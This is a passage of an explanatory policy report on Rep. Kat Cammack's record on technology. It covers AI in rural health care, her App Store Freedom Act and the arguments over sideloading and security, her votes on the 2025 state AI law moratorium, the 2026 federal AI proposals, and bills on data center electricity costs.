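Cammack said that in rural health care, AI can read scans and "pick up on things that may have been missed," allowing a limited number of doctors to serve more people. A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening supports the claim. Radiologists working with AI found 29 percent more cancers than those using the standard method, with a 44 percent lower reading workload. AI would fill only part of the gap in rural care, because patients would still need doctors and hospitals nearby for treatment.

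### Risk, testing and China

In her best-known remark from the podcast, Cammack warned that without foresight, AI could become a "Wild West," with "doomsdayers" wanting "to shut everything down," which would be "terrible for innovation." She clearly rejected a general halt, but the remark does not show how likely she thinks a catastrophe is, or whether she would support narrower measures such as mandatory testing of the most capable models.

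Her praise for the repeal of Biden's order does not settle the question either. The order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, but it also covered many other subjects, and her published quotations do not mention the testing provision. Neither the podcast write-up nor the FedScoop interview includes a statement from Cammack about AI causing a catastrophe, and both predate the AI-related cyber incidents of 2026. A few press releases from her office in spring 2026 deal with other matters, including farm policy and abortion. Her silence in so few documents does not indicate her position on these risks in 2026, which remains unclear.

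According to her Republican Study Committee biography, Cammack opposes Chinese nationals buying American farmland and the Chinese Communist Party gathering information through large technology companies. The Regulating AI Podcast's listing for the episode *AI Regulation and Governance* includes a segment on AI, chips and national security. In the quotations published by The American Bazaar, Cammack favors making more chips in the United States but does not address whether American companies should sell advanced chips to China.

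## App stores, state AI laws and data centers, 2025 to 2026

Cammack's main technology bill is the App Store Freedom Act (H.R. 3209), which she introduced on May 6, 2025. It would make Apple and Google accept rival app stores and payment systems on phones. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is her co-lead. Cammack's record on AI consists mostly of votes on large packages and on bills that almost everyone supported, so it shows less about her own views.

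### What the App Store Freedom Act would do

The *App Store Freedom Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) covers anyone who controls both an app store with more than 100 million American users and the operating system the store runs on. The bill names no companies, but Apple and Google clearly qualify. Microsoft might too, because the definition includes computers and the bill does not specify how to count users.

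The bill would let phone owners install apps and app stores from outside the company's own store, known as sideloading. They could also make those apps the default and hide or delete preinstalled ones. Android already allows sideloading, so this part of the bill would mainly change the iPhone.

Developers would get free access to the operating system features that Apple's and Google's own apps use, such as the chip for contactless payments. The companies could no longer make developers use their payment systems, forbid them to charge less elsewhere, or use confidential data from an app to compete with it.

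The bill would affect app store commissions indirectly, by letting developers sell elsewhere and tell users about it. An app store company could not restrict or charge for "legitimate business offers" that developers send to their users, such as a lower price on a developer's website. American Action Forum's *Evaluating the App Store Freedom Act* lists a limit on commissions among the bill's effects, but the bill does not set one.

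That wording may not settle whether Apple can charge developers for purchases made through links to outside payment pages. After a court ordered Apple to allow those links, it charged developers up to 27 percent on the resulting purchases. A federal judge found Apple in contempt in April 2025, a week before Cammack introduced her bill, and the Coalition for App Fairness, a developers' group, cited the ruling when it endorsed the bill. But the bill bans a fee on the message and does not mention a fee on the purchase that follows, so Apple could again argue that it can charge one.

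The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce the law as it enforces its rules against unfair or deceptive practices. A company would owe up to $1 million for each violation, in addition to the ordinary penalties. That is a trivial amount for Apple or Google unless courts count each affected developer or user as a separate violation. State attorneys general could also sue in federal court, but not while the federal government was suing the same company over the same violation. The bill gives developers no new right to sue.

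The law would take effect only when the FTC published guidance for the companies. The FTC would have to do this within 180 days, but it could delay the law by missing that deadline. Otherwise the bill leaves fairly little to the agency, because Congress would write the duties itself. This is consistent with Cammack's REINS Act, which aims to move costly decisions from agencies to Congress.

### Choice, prices and age checks

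Cammack told Bakich (2025), in *Kat Cammack Explains App Store Freedom Act, Taking on Google And Apple*, that since she had bought her phone, "I should decide what goes on this phone." She also said, in a statement quoted in The Ripon Advance's *App Store Freedom Act sponsored by Cammack*, that consumers and developers had "borne the brunt of anti-competitive practices" on the major app stores. She argues that competition would lower prices and give people more choice.

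Her third argument concerns children. At a press conference in November 2025, Cammack asked her audience to imagine parents building a store that sold only apps safe for children (Adams, 2025, *Florida Congresswoman Leads Effort to Challenge Big Tech Control Over App Stores*). Apple's current rules would not let them offer it on iPhones in the United States.

Cammack objects for the same reason to a rival approach, in which Apple and Google would check the age of everyone who uses their stores. She told Bakich that age verification was "a huge component" of online safety, but complained that Congress was "basically empowering Google and Apple" to do it. The two companies would collect more data about families and gain more control over what children see. Bakich's article also casts doubt on their judgment, reporting that Apple had rated some "nudify" apps, which use AI to undress people in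 photographs, as suitable for four-year-olds.

Age checks do have the drawback raised in the objection, since a company has to learn something about users to sort them by age. But Cammack's bill does not solve the problem. Its text never mentions children, parents or age, and a teenager who could install a strict app store could also install a lax one. Any benefit to families would depend on parental controls that worked across every store, which the bill does not require.

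### The security objection

Apple says Cammack's bill would undermine children's online safety and weaken privacy and security for everyone else, according to the Washington Examiner's *Apple says Cammack bill would undermine children’s online safety*. Apple checks every app before admitting it to the App Store, but an app from elsewhere might have had no such check.

Several conservative and free-market groups made the same argument in a joint letter in July 2026. Sheehan (2026) recounted in *Citizen Outreach Joins Coalition Fighting Bill That Would Weaken Phone Security* that the letter relied on Apple's and Google's own figures. Apple rejected over 2 million of the more than 9.1 million submissions it reviewed in 2025. Google blocked more than 1.75 million apps that broke its policies and banned over 80,000 developer accounts.

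Reviewers stop a great deal, but those numbers don't measure how much of it was dangerous. An app can break store rules by crashing, copying another app or avoiding Apple's payment system. A rival store could also run its own checks, and Apple has always let Mac users install software from outside its store.

The letter also cited the European Union, which has required Apple to allow sideloading since 2024. European officials then asked Apple for a way to stop government employees from sideloading apps on work phones. Sheehan called this hypocrisy, but employers commonly restrict what staff install on work devices, and doing so is compatible with letting people choose what to install on their own phones.

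Cammack doubts that the existing checks are as good as the companies claim. She has pointed out that Apple's store carries TikTok, Temu and other apps with Chinese ties, and said the companies "can spare me on the argument that they are vetting these apps." Her point is effective in debate, but an app can raise concerns about foreign influence without containing malware.

The critics' case is stronger on the bill's wording. The bill lets a company protect copyrights and trademarks and refuse to work with firms that the government has identified as security risks, but it has no general exception for measures against malware or fraud. Apple could probably still display a warning before someone installed an outside app, but it is unclear whether it could insist on scanning the app first, as it does in Europe. An exception for security measures that apply equally to Apple's own apps would address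 much of the objection while preserving the bill's main aim.

*The 'App Store Freedom Act' would be bad for freedom* (2026), published by the free-market magazine Reason, objected that the government would not have to prove market power or harm to competition, as it must in most antitrust cases, and that companies could not defend a practice by showing its benefits. It also argued that the bill would weaken American complaints about similar European rules. Both points have some force, but a bright-line rule is faster to enforce. Epic Games sued Apple in 2020, and the two were still fighting over compliance in 2025.

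Reason's evidence on prices is weaker. It noted that about 95 percent of apps in Apple's store are free and that Apple took no commission on 90 percent of the $1.4 trillion in sales it attributed to the store in 2025. But many free apps have in-app purchases, and most of the $1.4 trillion came from physical goods and advertising, on which Apple has never charged a commission. The dispute is about the other 10 percent, mostly digital goods and subscriptions, on which Apple's standard commission has been as high as 30 percent.

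Not all small developers agree with Cammack. ACT (2026), a trade association that gets much of its funding from Apple, told the House the bill "warrants particular concern." The Coalition for App Fairness is on the other side. Its members include Epic and Spotify, which would both save money if the bill passed.

### How far the bill has gone

By November 2025 the bill had five cosponsors, three Democrats and two Republicans. In December an Energy and Commerce subcommittee approved 18 bills on children's online safety, but its leaders left Cammack's off the markup agenda. "I am furious," she told the subcommittee, blaming "the pressure of Big Tech," according to Tech Policy Press. Trahan noted that Apple lobbyists had been on Capitol Hill the day before. The full committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, suggested that Apple's influence was not the reason.

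The subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade held a hearing on the bill on July 22, 2026. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Energy and Commerce Weekly Look Ahead* (2026) listed the session as a hearing, at which members take testimony and do not vote on bills, though one of the groups opposing the bill called the session a markup. Trahan told the subcommittee that the bill "does not set prices or pick winners," according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

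Fourteen months after its introduction, the bill had reached only the first stage of committee work. Like the REINS Act, it will lapse in January unless it becomes law first, and Cammack would then have to reintroduce it. It may do better than most of her bills in a Democratic House, since more Democrats than Republicans had signed on by late 2025 and the main obstacle so far has been a Republican chair's agenda.

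### The AI moratorium

Cammack's clearest votes on state AI laws were on a budget bill. In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a provision that would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems for ten years. General laws that treated AI like any other technology would have remained enforceable, as would laws that made AI easier to deploy. The same section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with AI.

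Supporters of this AI moratorium said it would give Congress time to write national rules before 50 states wrote their own. Opponents replied that it would remove existing protections immediately and leave Congress with little reason to hurry. The moratorium contained no safety or consumer rules to replace the state laws.

The committee approved its part of the budget bill on May 14, after a markup of more than 24 hours in which the parties disagreed on nearly everything. The full House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Warren Davidson of Ohio were the only Republicans to vote no. Cammack voted yes, as did Obernolte, Franklin and Donalds.

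Senators first tried to save the moratorium by tying it to federal broadband money. A later compromise to shorten it to five years collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate, including both of Florida's Republican senators, voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The House passed the Senate's version of the budget bill 218 to 214 on July 3, again with Cammack's support.

Cammack voted for the budget bill both with and without the moratorium. Her votes show that she was willing to accept it, but not that she wanted it, because the bill also contained Trump's tax cuts and most of his domestic agenda. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who voted yes in May, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have opposed the bill if she had.

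The moratorium would have suspended state rules without replacing them, whereas the national standard that Cammack called for in 2025 would replace them with federal rules. Her App Store Freedom Act follows the same model as a national standard. It would impose duties on app stores nationally and preempt state laws that impose the same duties, but leave state laws on fraud, contracts and unfair competition in place. If Cammack applied this model to AI, she would need to say what developers must do in exchange for relief from state rules.

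### The 2026 proposals

House Republicans moved toward that kind of exchange in 2026. The Great American AI Act appeared as a discussion draft in June, and the FRONTIER Act followed in July. Together they became the House's main proposal for national AI rules. The proposal combined audits and transparency requirements for large developers with limits on state law.

The arrangement addresses the strongest complaint about the moratorium because it would give the largest developers duties under federal law. Its value depends on details such as who chooses the auditors and what happens when an audit finds a problem. It depends just as much on how far the federal law limits state law. A federal law on frontier models, the most capable systems, could override only state laws on the same subject, or it could also override state rules on hiring software and chatbots without replacing them.

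The proposal should appeal to Cammack in some ways, because she wants one national standard and requirements aimed at large developers would spare the startups she worries about. But she has warned against a "heavy hand" and has not said in her published interviews whether she would accept mandatory audits. Her general support for a national standard does not commit her to this one. Cosponsoring the bill would be good evidence that she supports it, but members regularly vote for bills they never cosponsored, so not cosponsoring it would mean little.

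### Data centers

Republicans' most visible disagreement over AI is about data centers. The Trump administration wants them built quickly, and in July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up data center permits. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but his accompanying plan for federal legislation would leave most state rules on data centers in place.

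Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed the moratorium. In December 2025 he proposed letting local governments reject large data centers and barring utilities from passing the centers' costs on to residents. Donalds, the Republican nominee for governor in 2026, also favored limits, despite having Trump's endorsement. *Data centers divide Florida governor's race as voters question the AI boom* (Saunders, 2026) reported that Donalds and his Democratic opponent, David Jolly, still disagreed over how welcoming the state should be to data centers. The argument had widened by mid-September, when *Floridians are raising the alarms over data centers and AI* (Perry, 2026) described sharper alarm about AI's threat to jobs and even to civilization.

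The dispute continued after the election. In Auburndale, a small city between Tampa and Orlando, more than 1,000 residents mobilized against a proposed data center, according to *Could tech giants eye Florida for data centers after midterms?* (Bayron, 2026). Some feared that restrictions in other states would push large projects into Florida.

Congress has focused on what customers pay for electricity, where the two Republican camps can agree. On July 21, 2026, the Energy and Commerce Committee approved the Ratepayer Protection Act, sponsored by Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat. The bill would require state utility regulators to consider a standard under which data centers that draw at least 100 megawatts pay the full cost of the power plants and lines they need. States could reject the standard after considering it, and Broadband Breakfast's *House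 Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands* (2026) quoted Evans as saying the bill "does not impose a federal mandate."

An earlier version covered any large non-residential customer, including factories, but committee leaders narrowed it to data centers before the markup. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, objected that households could still pay for other large users. Democrats supported the bill but wanted more, and Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, called for "real, substantial guardrails" on the centers' effects on air, water and the power grid.

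The committee approved the bill by 52 votes to 0, so Cammack either voted for it or did not vote. The same is true of several related measures:

| Bill | What it would do | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Have states consider making data centers pay for grid upgrades | 52–0 |
| High-Capacity Grid Act | Require power lines that carry more electricity in some projects | 49–0 |
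| Load Forecasting Enhancement Act | Improve forecasts of electricity demand | 47–0 |
| Affordable Innovation for the Grid Act | Study how AI could help run the grid | 44–0 |
| Protecting Families from AI Data Center Energy Costs Act | Convene regulators and users to discuss who should pay | 44–0 |
| Advanced Transmission Technology to Reduce Rates Act | Create a public clearinghouse on new grid technology | 39–10 |

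Legis1 (2026) called the last of these the most contested energy bill of the session. The count alone does not show which side Cammack took.

The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act on September 16 by 417 votes to 3. The vote followed weeks of debate among House Republicans over the growing backlash against data centers, according to Portuondo and Davidson's *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers* (2026). Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) noted that both lead sponsors and many of the Republican cosponsors were in competitive races. The nearly unanimous vote reflects how little the bill requires of anyone. It lets members oppose higher electricity bills without opposing data centers, and it does not address the concerns about water, noise and location that bring residents to meetings in places like Auburndale.

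Cammack's remarks about energy are consistent with the bill, because she wants more power plants of nearly every kind and the bill is about who pays for them. The remarks do not show whether she would let a Florida county reject a data center, as DeSantis proposed. She could find that choice harder to avoid now that she chairs the state's Republican delegation, whose members will hear from both the White House and their own voters.

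### Cammack and three other Republicans

Cammack is most comparable to Obernolte. Both served on the House AI Task Force, sit on Energy and Commerce, help lead the RSC's technology task force and want a national AI standard. But Obernolte has published a discussion draft of a standard and sponsored the bipartisan bill that grew out of the House task force's report, while Cammack has argued for the idea mainly in interviews. She has focused her legislative work on app stores, where she is more willing than many Republicans to regulate large companies directly.

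Franklin also served on the House AI Task Force and voted the same way as Cammack on the budget bill in May and July 2025. He is not on Energy and Commerce, so he took no part in the July 2026 markup. He has a more direct local interest in the data center dispute because he represents part of Polk County, where Auburndale is located.

Donalds cast the same two budget votes as Cammack, then moved toward limits on data centers while running for governor. Candidates for governor have to answer for local power bills and land use, which House members can usually leave to others. The two may therefore differ as much because of the offices they sought in 2026 as because of any disagreement about AI.
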